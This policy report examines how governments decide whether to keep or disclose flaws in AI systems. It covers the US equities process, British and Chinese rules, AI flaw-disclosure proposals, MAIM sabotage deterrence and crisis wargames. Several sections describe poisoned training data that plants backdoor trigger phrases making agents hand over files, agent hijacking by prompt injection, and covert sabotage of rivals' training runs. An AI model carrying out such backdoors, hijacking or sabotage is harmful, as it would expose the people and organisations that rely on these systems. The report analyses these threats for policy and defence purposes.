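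Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the best models are becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the governments of the countries that make them can now cut off everyone else within days. Attackers would keep similar capabilities through open-weight models and false accounts. A country could therefore lose its defensive tools while still facing AI-assisted attacks. Building a rival model is not realistic for most states, since a single leading-edge computing cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of measures, including negotiated guarantees of access and open-weight models on computers under national control, which might cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

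The suspension also shows that a state whose companies supply an AI system can cut off a rival's access without exploiting any flaw. This can also hurt the state that does it, as the June order cut off American customers along with foreign ones.

Open-weight models are a sensible precaution against such orders, but they probably increase countries' exposure to shared flaws. If many governments fall back on Qwen or Kimi, an attack on either model family will work in more places. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise states to keep copies of the models they have lawfully obtained instead of relying on access to a website. Nobody abroad can switch off a stored copy, but the foreign maker also cannot repair flaws in it.

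Open-weight models may not remain available as a fallback. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that both Washington and Beijing had signalled plans to restrict them. The suspension is only one reason these models have spread. Resilient Cyber argues that cost also matters, and Park's figures show American companies moving to Chinese models well before June.

### Three targets compared

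When a government finds a flaw in a foreign AI system, its own country's exposure to that flaw depends heavily on the kind of system. The table compares three kinds, assuming that none shares a base model or training data with domestic systems.

| Foreign target | Who might run it at home | Who can repair it | Exposure at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used open-weight model | Anyone, often inside another product | The maker can publish a new version, but nobody can update every copy | Highest, and hardest to measure |
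| Closed commercial model | Customers of the service | The maker, for all users at once | Lower, and the maker can count the users |
| Military system built for one country | Nobody | That country's armed forces and their suppliers | Close to zero |

According to Ramp's figures, American businesses are far more likely to pay for Anthropic's closed models than for a platform that serves open models. If Washington kept a flaw in Claude secret to use against foreign groups that access Claude through false accounts, it would probably put more American companies at risk than if it kept secret a flaw in Qwen, an open Chinese model.

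Military systems may also have more in common with civilian ones than the table assumes. Ondrejka points out that classified networks cut off from the internet cannot use a commercial online service, so they need models that run on their own hardware, and the best free ones increasingly come from China. According to Defense One, the Pentagon wants AI that it can control and run without large data centres. Other armed forces presumably have similar needs, which makes open-weight models an attractive base for their systems too.

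An invented example shows how much a shared base model could matter. Suppose a foreign army builds its intelligence-analysis tool on an open-weight model that 10% of systems at home also use, and an attack on the tool works on half of those systems. Exposure at home is then 5% instead of zero. If the possible loss is 1,000, as in the earlier worked example, 50 is at risk, which is above the threshold of 40 for private disclosure with a half fix and frequent rediscovery. A shared training set could have a similar effect, since poisoned pictures could put the same backdoor into two recognition systems that share no code.

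An agency could improve on the usage surveys by testing its attack on the models that organisations in its own country use most. It can download the open-weight ones and test them in secret. To test systems that companies have adapted privately, it would need the owners' help, and asking could reveal the flaw.

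## How governments decide whether to disclose a flaw

An American agency that finds a flaw cannot decide alone to keep it secret. Since 2010 the United States has had a Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which departments that secrecy would harm can argue with those it would help. The current rules are in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter. Britain has a similar process, while China requires companies to report flaws to the state. All three countries wrote their rules with ordinary software in mind.

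### The American process

When an agency learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known, it must notify the NSA, which acts as secretariat, and recommend either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The NSA tells the other agencies within one business day. They then have five business days to say whether they have a stake in the decision and whether they agree with the recommendation. If one objects, the agencies have seven business days to reach agreement, and if they can't, the matter goes to the Equities Review Board.

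The board meets monthly. Its members come from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. They look for a consensus and vote if they can't reach one. An agency with a stake can contest the result, which sends the case to the National Security Council. Companies and independent researchers have no seat on the board and cannot appeal.

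The charter's default is to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The agency informs the maker of a flaw it will disclose, within seven business days if possible. The board reviews any decision to let an agency keep a flaw secret every year.

Members weigh four groups of questions:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, what access an attacker needs, how likely rivals are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether the maker will produce a patch that users install.
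- **Operations:** how valuable the flaw is against important targets, and whether the agency could get the same result another way.
- **Companies:** how relations with industry would suffer if the secret came out.
- **Allies:** how relations with other countries would suffer.

Most of the numbers in the worked example above correspond to questions in the charter. Exposure depends on who uses the product, r on how likely rivals are to find the flaw, f on the patch, and b on the flaw's operational value. The charter has no formula for combining the answers, so two boards could reach opposite decisions from the same facts.

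Some flaws never reach the board. A classified annex exempts those covered by agreements with partners or linked to sensitive operations, although agencies must report how many they hold. In 2016, before the current charter, the FBI paid for a tool that opened the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. This problem could be more common with AI, because an attack can work reliably even when nobody, including the seller, can explain why.

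The government publishes very little about the results. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, it disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new to the process and 10 had been kept in earlier years, so the yearly reviews sometimes change a decision. But the published figure doesn't include the number of flaws kept. If the NSA's old claim of disclosing 91% still held, the government would have kept about three of the new flaws it reviewed that year, whereas at a rate of 50% it would have kept 29.

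The NSA, which runs the secretariat, has mixed interests. Critics can fairly object that it gains a great deal from secrecy, but it also has to defend American systems. Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them. Michael Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, and Jason Healey studies cyber conflict.

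### Britain and China

GCHQ, which both hacks foreign targets and defends British networks, published its disclosure process in 2018. It starts by presuming that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw and passes disagreements to a board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs the committee above the board, and the most difficult decisions can go to the Foreign Secretary. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process, providing outside scrutiny of a kind that the American charter lacks.

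The British rules exempt software that is "vulnerable by design" or no longer supported by its maker. GCHQ reasons that "there is no security benefit in fixing a single vulnerability in inherently vulnerable software". That makes sense for an old product with a hundred known holes, but it could exempt much of modern AI. David C, writing for GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully fix agent hijacking. If that makes agents vulnerable by design, GCHQ could keep any hijacking attack secret without a review. In *Securing AI*, a CSET policy brief, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) warn that such reasoning could leave users of many AI systems unaware of the risks.

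Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that make network products, including software, to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The regulations also restrict what researchers may publish before a fix exists and bar them from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the maker. A voluntary UN norm encourages states to report flaws responsibly, but under the Chinese rule the government receives reports whether or not it passes anything on.

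The ministry has shown that it expects to hear about flaws early. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, and the company told the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

There is good evidence that Chinese intelligence can see the reports. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso found that reports in the ministry's database go to organisations that include part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. It is harder to show that spies use them. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the first full year of the new rule. The timing fits, but Chinese groups were also improving their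 own research, and nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a particular report. Still, it would be surprising if an intelligence service with early access to serious flaws never used any.

### Two AI flaws under the American criteria

Consider two hypothetical discoveries by the NSA. The first is that someone has poisoned web pages used to train a popular Chinese open-weight model, so that a certain phrase makes agents built on the model hand over files. The second is a pattern that makes the image classifier in a foreign army's drones miss trucks.

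The charter's criteria give fairly clear answers to several questions about these flaws.

| Question | Poisoned open-weight model | Foreign drone's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How many people at home use it? | Many, often inside other products, with no reliable count | Nobody, unless it shares a base model or training data with domestic systems |
| What access does an attacker need? | A way to put text in front of the model | Control over what the drone sees |
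| Are others likely to find the flaw? | Whoever planted it already knows | The drone's owner might, through testing |
| What is it worth in operations? | Files from foreign offices that use the model | Hidden vehicles in a war |
| What if the secret came out? | Anger from allies and American companies that use the model | Little harm to relations with either |

Given these answers, the board should disclose the poisoning and let the NSA keep the pattern, as long as the NSA has tested it on American classifiers. Both decisions seem right. The difficulties come from the charter's assumptions.

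The charter clearly covers the poisoned model, because someone has tampered with it and it leaks files. The drone's classifier is less clear, because it works as its makers intended and is brittle in the way that all image classifiers are. The charter excludes publicly known flaws, which it defines as those the maker is aware of or those with information in the public domain, and thousands of papers describe this kind of brittleness. It also excludes the misuse of a product's ordinary features and the discovery that a product has no security by design. An agency could use any of these rules to keep the pattern without a review. It could make the same argument about hijacking, since an AI agent that follows text in a document is using an ordinary feature. The better reading is that the general weakness is public but the working attack is new, so the attack belongs in the review process.

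A backdoor that an American agency planted would be even harder to classify. The charter covers flaws that the government has newly discovered, and an agency might argue that it hadn't discovered something it made, even though the backdoor would be as dangerous to American users of the model as a discovered flaw.

Ordinary software flaws are listed in a public catalogue called CVE, with a standard name for the affected product and a category for the type of error. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain why AI fits this system badly. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a single wrong answer isn't worth reporting. There is also no clear line between a model that an attacker has exploited and one that is simply wrong. When they wrote, they knew of only two catalogue entries for flaws in machine learning itself. A well-known method of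 evading Cylance's malware detector got a public warning but no entry.

Counting each trigger phrase as a separate flaw affects the government's statistics as well as its filing. Suppose 40 phrases trigger the same backdoor, and the NSA discloses 36 of them. It could report a disclosure rate of 90%, but if the maker blocked only those 36 phrases, the other four would still work. The board would need to decide whether to disclose the backdoor as a whole.

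**Who the maker is.** The obvious maker of the poisoned model is the Chinese company that trained it, but other companies have adapted the model and sell products built on it, and they may be the only ones who can protect their customers. If Chinese regulators treat an AI model as a network product, the Chinese company would also have 48 hours to report the flaw to the ministry, and Chinese intelligence might read the report before most users had heard of the problem. A private warning to the maker, often the better choice in the worked example, would then keep the flaw from criminals but might not keep it from Chinese intelligence. Washington could warn the large American users at the same time, though it doesn't know who all of them are.

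The question hardly arises for the drone. Its maker is a foreign defence company, and no government would warn it.

The charter is based on the expectation that makers will patch the flaws they hear about. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to protect image classifiers from slightly altered pictures. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images and lowered accuracy from 79% to 62%, yet the alterations still worked more than half the time. A fix can also create a new weakness. For example, a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from a classifier may make it easier to trigger detections of tanks that aren't there.

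Makers may also decide that a fix isn't worth the money. OpenAI noticed an error in the data for GPT-3, its leading model in 2020, but didn't fix it because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. The maker of the poisoned model might make the same choice. Even if it fixed the model, copies already downloaded would keep the backdoor.

Although the charter emphasises patches, it also requires board members to consider whether users can protect themselves by configuring the product differently, and it lets agencies take other steps if a maker refuses to act. Users of the poisoned model, for example, could stop their agents from sending files while the agents are reading text from strangers. The maker cannot change the settings on users' computers, which is a reason to warn users directly.

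One consideration is how severe the flaw is. The usual scoring system rates software flaws from 0 to 10, which works best when a flaw has roughly the same effect wherever it occurs. But a poisoned AI model might only embarrass a company that uses it to answer customers' questions, while exposing another company's trade secrets. The severity of a pattern that fools a drone's image classifier depends on how often it works in the field. Lohn and Hoffman note that paint meant to hide a mobile missile launcher could fail if the classifier recognised the launcher in a single frame from the wrong angle. An agency that reported only a laboratory success rate would exaggerate both the value of the attack and the danger at home.

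Flaws that seem minor can also become serious in combination, as they did in CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. The board considers whether a flaw could cause harm alone, but it shouldn't be much reassured if the flaw couldn't. The security company Rapid7 wants public records of flaws to include the risk of combining them with others. It also warns that EPSS, a system that predicts which flaws attackers will use, may underestimate what attackers can now do with AI because it learns from their past behaviour.

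The yearly review is also too infrequent for attacks on AI systems. A new version of the drone's software could make the pattern useless within weeks, and an American company could adopt a model with the same weakness just as quickly. A government that keeps such an attack therefore needs to test it again whenever the target or an important domestic model changes.

### Proposals for disclosing AI flaws

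Because patches for AI flaws are weak, Lohn and Hoffman's main recommendation is that people who discover flaws inform users and their security teams as well as makers. They also want discoverers to recommend ways to limit the damage, such as adding a second sensor or checking where training data came from. This would weaken the common argument that disclosure is pointless when the maker can't patch the flaw, since users might still switch off a feature or keep sensitive files away from it.

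They also recommend that disclosures include working attacks more often than software disclosures do, because an organisation that has adapted its model has to test an attack to find out whether it works on its version. They thought this was fairly safe because attacks on AI tended to be unreliable outside the laboratory. That view was reasonable in 2022 and still is for painted vehicles, but it is now much less reasonable for agents, because a hijacking text can work on many of them unchanged and criminals can send it out cheaply. Giving the working attack only to verified security teams and publishing a description would keep most of the benefit.

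Cattell and colleagues propose a separate system, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, modelled on the way researchers already report software flaws. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the model's stated purpose and limits. Each maker would publish a detailed description of what its model is and isn't for, and the description would expand to include common uses the maker hadn't foreseen. Automatic checks would confirm that others can reproduce a reported problem. An independent panel would settle disputes, because a maker could otherwise dismiss a valid report by saying that its model's error rate is within normal limits.

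The proposal would help with the poisoned model. No sensible description of the model's purpose would include handing files to a stranger, and a panel could decide whether 40 phrases are one flaw or many. The proposal would do little for the drone, because armies don't publish descriptions of what their systems are meant to do. An intelligence agency would also be reluctant to show its evidence to an independent panel, since the evidence might reveal how the agency found the flaw.

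An agency that wants to disclose a flaw may find that the company has no channel for reporting it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no such channel. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies, and among those, acceptance of reports varied a great deal with the type of flaw.

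| Type of flaw | Share that accept reports |
|---|---|
| Copying a model through its answers | 90% |
| Inputs altered to fool a model | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Invented facts | 17% |

The pattern is more encouraging for governments than the overall figures, because companies usually accept reports of the flaws that interest a foreign intelligence service most, such as hijacking and evasion. But these percentages describe a small group of companies that had thought about the question, and accepting a report doesn't commit a company to fixing the flaw. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers told several companies that one hidden change to a text could mislead their language models, and most did not fix the problem at the time.

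Their sample came from lists that the research company Gartner compiles for corporate buyers, so it provides little evidence about the many developers who adapt an open-weight model and post the result online. Those developers are probably harder to reach.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In 2026 the American government changed how it handles flaws that others find. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws discovered with AI. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Pentagon jointly manage it. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse checks reports, removes duplicates, tries to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, and passes confirmed flaws to the software's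 makers through a platform CISA already used for this.

The volume of reports explains why officials wanted such a system. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that Project Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, or more than 1,000 a day. Through the project, Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers access to a powerful model. Checking is also becoming cheap. A Microsoft tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in the core of the Linux operating system.

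Fixing flaws is much slower. A study cited by Bloomberg Opinion found that last year companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. A clearinghouse can send warnings faster, but it can't install patches on other people's computers. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, though they expected it to help organisations decide what to fix first.

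That more modest role could still be valuable, because most flaws hardly matter. Google's analysts found that attackers had used about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of the year, although that figure excludes secret use by intelligence services. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay of CISA said in October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases and that people could safely ignore most flaws. He wants proof that an attacker could exploit a flaw before he tells anyone to act on it.

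Companies that report to Gold Eagle have reason to ask who else will see their findings. The Pentagon, one of Gold Eagle's three managers, includes the NSA and Cyber Command, which carries out military hacking. The charter generally excludes flaws that outside researchers find and intend to disclose quickly, so the Equities Review Board would not normally consider withholding them. But an agency that saw a report early could still use the flaw until the patch came out. American officials have the same suspicion about China's rule. The important differences are that reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary and that its stated purpose is to get flaws fixed. A published rule barring offensive use of incoming reports would make the difference clearer.

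Gold Eagle handles software flaws that AI finds, and most of its work leads towards a patch. It is less suited to design flaws in AI systems themselves. For those, advice on what an agent should not be allowed to do may be the most useful thing to send out.

### The case for replacing the present process

Healey and Daniel argue that AI will soon uncover so many flaws that the United States must change its equities process, through which it decides which ones to keep for offensive operations. Daniel used to run that process, which gives his view some weight. Rapid7 has also called for the process to be updated, and *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that disclosure must become a coordinated national and international effort, partly because both the United States and China can now find flaws with AI.

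Suppose that an agency's AI model finds 1,000 new flaws a month, that other agencies object to the agency's recommendation in a tenth of cases, and that the board spends ten minutes on each dispute. The board would need about 17 hours of meetings a month for that agency alone. Ten minutes is also very little time to decide on something like EternalBlue. The staff, who have five business days to answer each of the 1,000 submissions, would be overwhelmed before the board.

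One solution is to disclose almost every flaw automatically and require an agency to make a case for each one it wants to keep. This would follow the charter's default more closely than the present procedure, and the board could spend its time on a few dozen serious cases. Disclosure would also set the agencies back less than it once did, because AI makes it easier to find replacement flaws. But automatic disclosure could release flaws faster than makers can patch them, so the government would need to prioritise the most dangerous ones.

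If rivals can search the same code with similar models, they are more likely to find any flaw that the United States keeps secret. As the worked example showed, disclosing a fixable flaw then becomes worthwhile even when the possible loss at home is much smaller. This is a strong argument for keeping fewer flaws in popular software secret.

Automatic disclosure would work less well for AI systems. A program like CAISI's automated attacker can produce new attacks on a model as long as someone pays for the computing power, and sending each one to the maker would mostly help it block those particular attacks. The board would do better to review a family of attacks on a model once, with test results from the systems that Americans use. If it let an agency keep the family secret, it could still require a public warning about the general weakness and advice on limiting the damage, since neither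 would reveal the attacks.

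## Deterrence by sabotage and the crisis exercises that test it

A government that keeps an attack on foreign AI secret may hope never to use it, because a rival that fears the attack may hold back. The best-known plan for such deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state can sabotage a rival's bid for dominant AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. There is no historical test of MAIM, so the nearest evidence comes from exercises in which people play leaders in a crisis.

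### The argument for MAIM

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Those rivals would have no reason to trust a promise of peaceful use, so they would treat the project to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival.

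The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a lead this small could frighten a rival, because it could grow very quickly if AI systems took over AI research entirely, a process they call an intelligence recursion. People would supervise such research only lightly, so the state running it might also lose control of the result, a risk that would alarm its allies as well as its enemies.

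Rivals would also have the means to interfere. A leading model needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

A worried state would start with espionage, to find out how far the project had got. It could then covertly sabotage training runs and, as a last resort, openly destroy data centres. Attacks on design flaws belong mostly to the middle step, covert sabotage. For example, a state could poison the data for a model in training, or hijack the AI agents that help a company's engineers.

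The threat of sabotage deters only if each side can see roughly what the other is building, can stop it, and knows what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss these thresholds, escalate in steps, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres could eventually replace some spying.

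MAIM's proponents present it as a description of how states would probably behave anyway, and say their proposals would make unjustified attacks less likely. That is different from calling for attacks, though in places they come close to doing so. They write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a rival had a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes a prediction from a recommendation and says that *Superintelligence Strategy* defended both. The prediction is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. It depends on three premises: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone, China will use sabotage to prevent this, and Washington will back down rather than risk a world war.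 If each premise were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three holding would be only about 50%. The recommendation is that both countries should advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage, and it also assumes that no safer path is available.

RAND's game-theory paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the American-Chinese race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other. In MAIM, by contrast, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make actual sabotage rare. The model's result follows from the payoffs its author chose, so it shows that mutual sabotage could be a stable outcome, not that it is likely.

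### The objections and the replies

Nuclear deterrence depends on an event that nobody could miss. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM has no equally clear line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a usable threshold, and that vague threats can work too. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

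That example is weaker than it looks, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Everyone would also notice a blackout, whereas a company can hand its research over to AI gradually, so there may be no particular day on which it crosses the line. David Abecassis, another critic, adds that autonomous research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. If so, a rival would have time to act, but it could start only after it found out about the research.

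Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states cannot see each other's AI development early or clearly enough for deterrence to work. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem and that inspections would reduce it. They are probably right about inspections, if states agree to them. Without inspections, satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A state could also spread a project across several ordinary commercial sites, so that destroying one of them would achieve little.

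States that fear sabotage will protect their projects, and covert attacks will probably be the first to stop working. If a company guards its training data, vets its staff and disconnects its main computers from the internet, a rival may be left with only physical attack. Hendrycks and Khoja see some benefit in this, because protection diverts resources from research. They would also treat heavy protection combined with a refusal to negotiate as a sign of hostile intent. But companies need the same protection against thieves and other criminals. This is the security dilemma again, and MAIM also gives governments an odd incentive to leave their own best laboratories open to attack.

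Covert sabotage may be a weak threat even against today's defences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, though he thinks AI will change some of the reasons. A state that gained only a few months from each attack, as with Stuxnet, would have to succeed repeatedly against a victim that was now on its guard.

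Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that victims could tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attribution doesn't matter, because MAIM works by stopping dangerous projects, and the risk of being stopped deters a developer whoever is responsible. But they also want early, limited sabotage to communicate a state's growing alarm, and that message has little effect if the victim can't identify the sender. The victim might not even realise it had been sabotaged, since a poisoned training run could look like an engineering mistake.

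Doubt about who launched an attack seems to slow retaliation. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes crisis games in which players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind a cyberattack. In one game, a private security firm blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another blamed activists, and the NSA had not yet reached a conclusion. Some players were still willing to accuse Russia publicly and start retaliating. Uncertainty can therefore allow more time for investigation, but it can also lead a government to punish the wrong country. A channel for explaining incidents, such as the one the United States and China have announced, could reduce that risk.

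Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic question about incentives. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project, which is also what sabotage would cost it. It might as well carry on and hope. Suppose success is worth 100 to the state, sabotage would stop the project with probability s, and being sabotaged costs a further D in wasted money and other damage. Carrying on is better than giving up whenever

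(1 − s) × 100 > s × D

Sabotage that works 60% of the time deters only if D is more than about 67, but at 90% D need only be more than about 11. Most attacks on design flaws are probably unreliable and do little lasting damage, which would make them poor deterrents. Bombing a data centre would be more reliable and do the victim more harm, so a state that wanted its threat to work would be drawn towards the most dangerous option.

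Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Limited sabotage could push the state towards less risky research methods, and its refusal to negotiate would make its intentions clear. These aims are more modest and more plausible than preventing superintelligence.

The remaining objection is that MAIM rewards striking early, before a rival improves its security or retrains a compromised model. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state might strike on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree about the danger but attribute it to the AI race rather than to MAIM. In their view, countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models. The important question is whether the race would be less dangerous with MAIM than without it, and neither side has evidence that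 could settle it.

### Threats that survive being shown

A state can prove that its missiles can reach a rival's data centres without making the missiles useless, but revealing a hidden way into the rival's training system helps the rival close it. If the state keeps quiet, the rival may underestimate the danger and refuse to back down. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that cyber operations against nuclear command systems give states rational reasons to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. That can lead to a fight that neither side would have chosen if both had known the facts.

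Design flaws are a partial exception, because they are more likely to survive a demonstration. A state could also demonstrate an attack on another system and keep its planned attack secret. But if the rival then tightened its defences, the state would be less sure that the planned attack still worked, and might have no safe way to check.

Secret attacks of this kind are more useful to carry out than to threaten, especially if they may soon stop working. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. A state with temporary access to an enemy's systems has a reason to act before it loses that access, possibly using conventional forces as well.

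### What players did with a secret exploit

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame played by 580 people in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, MIT, Argentina, Norway and Thailand. The exploit in the game attacked nuclear command systems, not AI, but the game is still the best available evidence on how people behave when they hold a powerful secret attack that may not last.

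Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state and worked through two crises in about three hours. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took over the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team an exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command, a vulnerability in its own, both or neither.

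According to the instructions, the exploit would probably work and would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. It was fairly covert, though the neighbour might eventually trace it. Teams with a vulnerability read almost the same description of an exploit that the neighbour had against them.

| What the team had | Used the exploit, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Raised nuclear alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
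|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | About half that rate | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | None given | None given | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | None given | None given | 28% | 0% |

Most teams with an exploit held it back at first and used it once the neighbour invaded. Having a vulnerability of their own made teams more cautious in the first crisis but not in the second. Some teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability said they felt pressure to attack the neighbour's nuclear command because their own was exposed. This counts against the "mutual" part of MAIM, which assumes that states will hold back when each can damage the other.

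No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. About 9% did in the second, or roughly ten teams at most, and all of them held the exploit. Half of the teams held it, so if eight teams had used nuclear weapons and the exploit made no difference, the chance that all eight held it would be about 0.4%. The exploit therefore probably mattered. The gap between 21% and 11% comes from only a few teams and could easily be due to chance.

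Conventional attacks are more worrying because many more teams planned them. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear weapons. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four left it out. A temporary advantage from the cyberattack had made riskier military action look possible. A government that thought it could blind an air-defence system's AI for a day might likewise think it could send in its aircraft.

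Players were also overconfident in the exploit. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included a cyberattack on nuclear command in their second plan, and many of those teams relied on it heavily. The descriptions of exploits and vulnerabilities were equally uncertain, but teams tended to trust the exploits and play down the vulnerabilities.

The study did not count how many teams revealed their exploit, but some teams described their intentions in written plans. One team intended to launch the cyberattack, admit it, and give the neighbour three hours to withdraw. Another wanted to keep the attack hidden while showing that it could defend itself, two aims that are hard to combine. Both teams planned to send a message by using the exploit rather than by disclosing it first. Players often chose to use the exploit because they saw it as less escalatory than the alternatives, partly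 because it was covert. Those who held back mostly wanted to save it for later or feared nuclear retaliation.

Teams that had only a vulnerability became more careful about nuclear weapons, and several players explained that they weren't sure their own weapons would work. But some teams responded by letting junior commanders launch without further orders, or by automating the launch. One team planned to tell the neighbour that it had done so. Automation would remove the vulnerable link to the leadership, but an enemy might then deceive the automatic system. A cabinet that fears sabotage could therefore come to depend more on machines that other states know how to fool.

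Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, also argues that the cyberattacks most likely to cause escalation are those that exploit trust in data to degrade decisions. Evasion and data poisoning do this when leaders rely on AI to interpret sensor data. The argument is theoretical, and the 2023 game did not test it, because the exploit in that game cut off the ability to launch but gave no one false information.

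Schneider and colleagues made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, so that if it had no effect, nobody could blame its weakness. In a real attack on a foreign military AI, the attacker would be much less sure that the exploit would transfer to the target and survive the latest update. An adviser who explained this might persuade a cabinet to wait. But players who planned around an exploit that nobody had given them would probably not have listened carefully to such advice.

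### Red Kraken

On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of two House committees played the American government and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* says that the agent, which gave the exercise its name, had learned from Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in summer 2027 with Chinese military drills that cut Taiwan off. Beijing wanted to delay the movement of American forces, and Washington had to protect the transport networks those forces needed.

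Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were ordinary infrastructure such as ports and freight railways. The other five involved AI or the data it uses: stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, logistics software and prompt injection. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

In the first move, the American team spread its defences, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. In the second, the agent attacked ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with the military. In the third, its aim shifted from stopping cargo to misleading the people and systems that decide where cargo goes. It attacked undefended AI software that forecasts demand and plans routes, and tried to corrupt training data, inputs and approval procedures.

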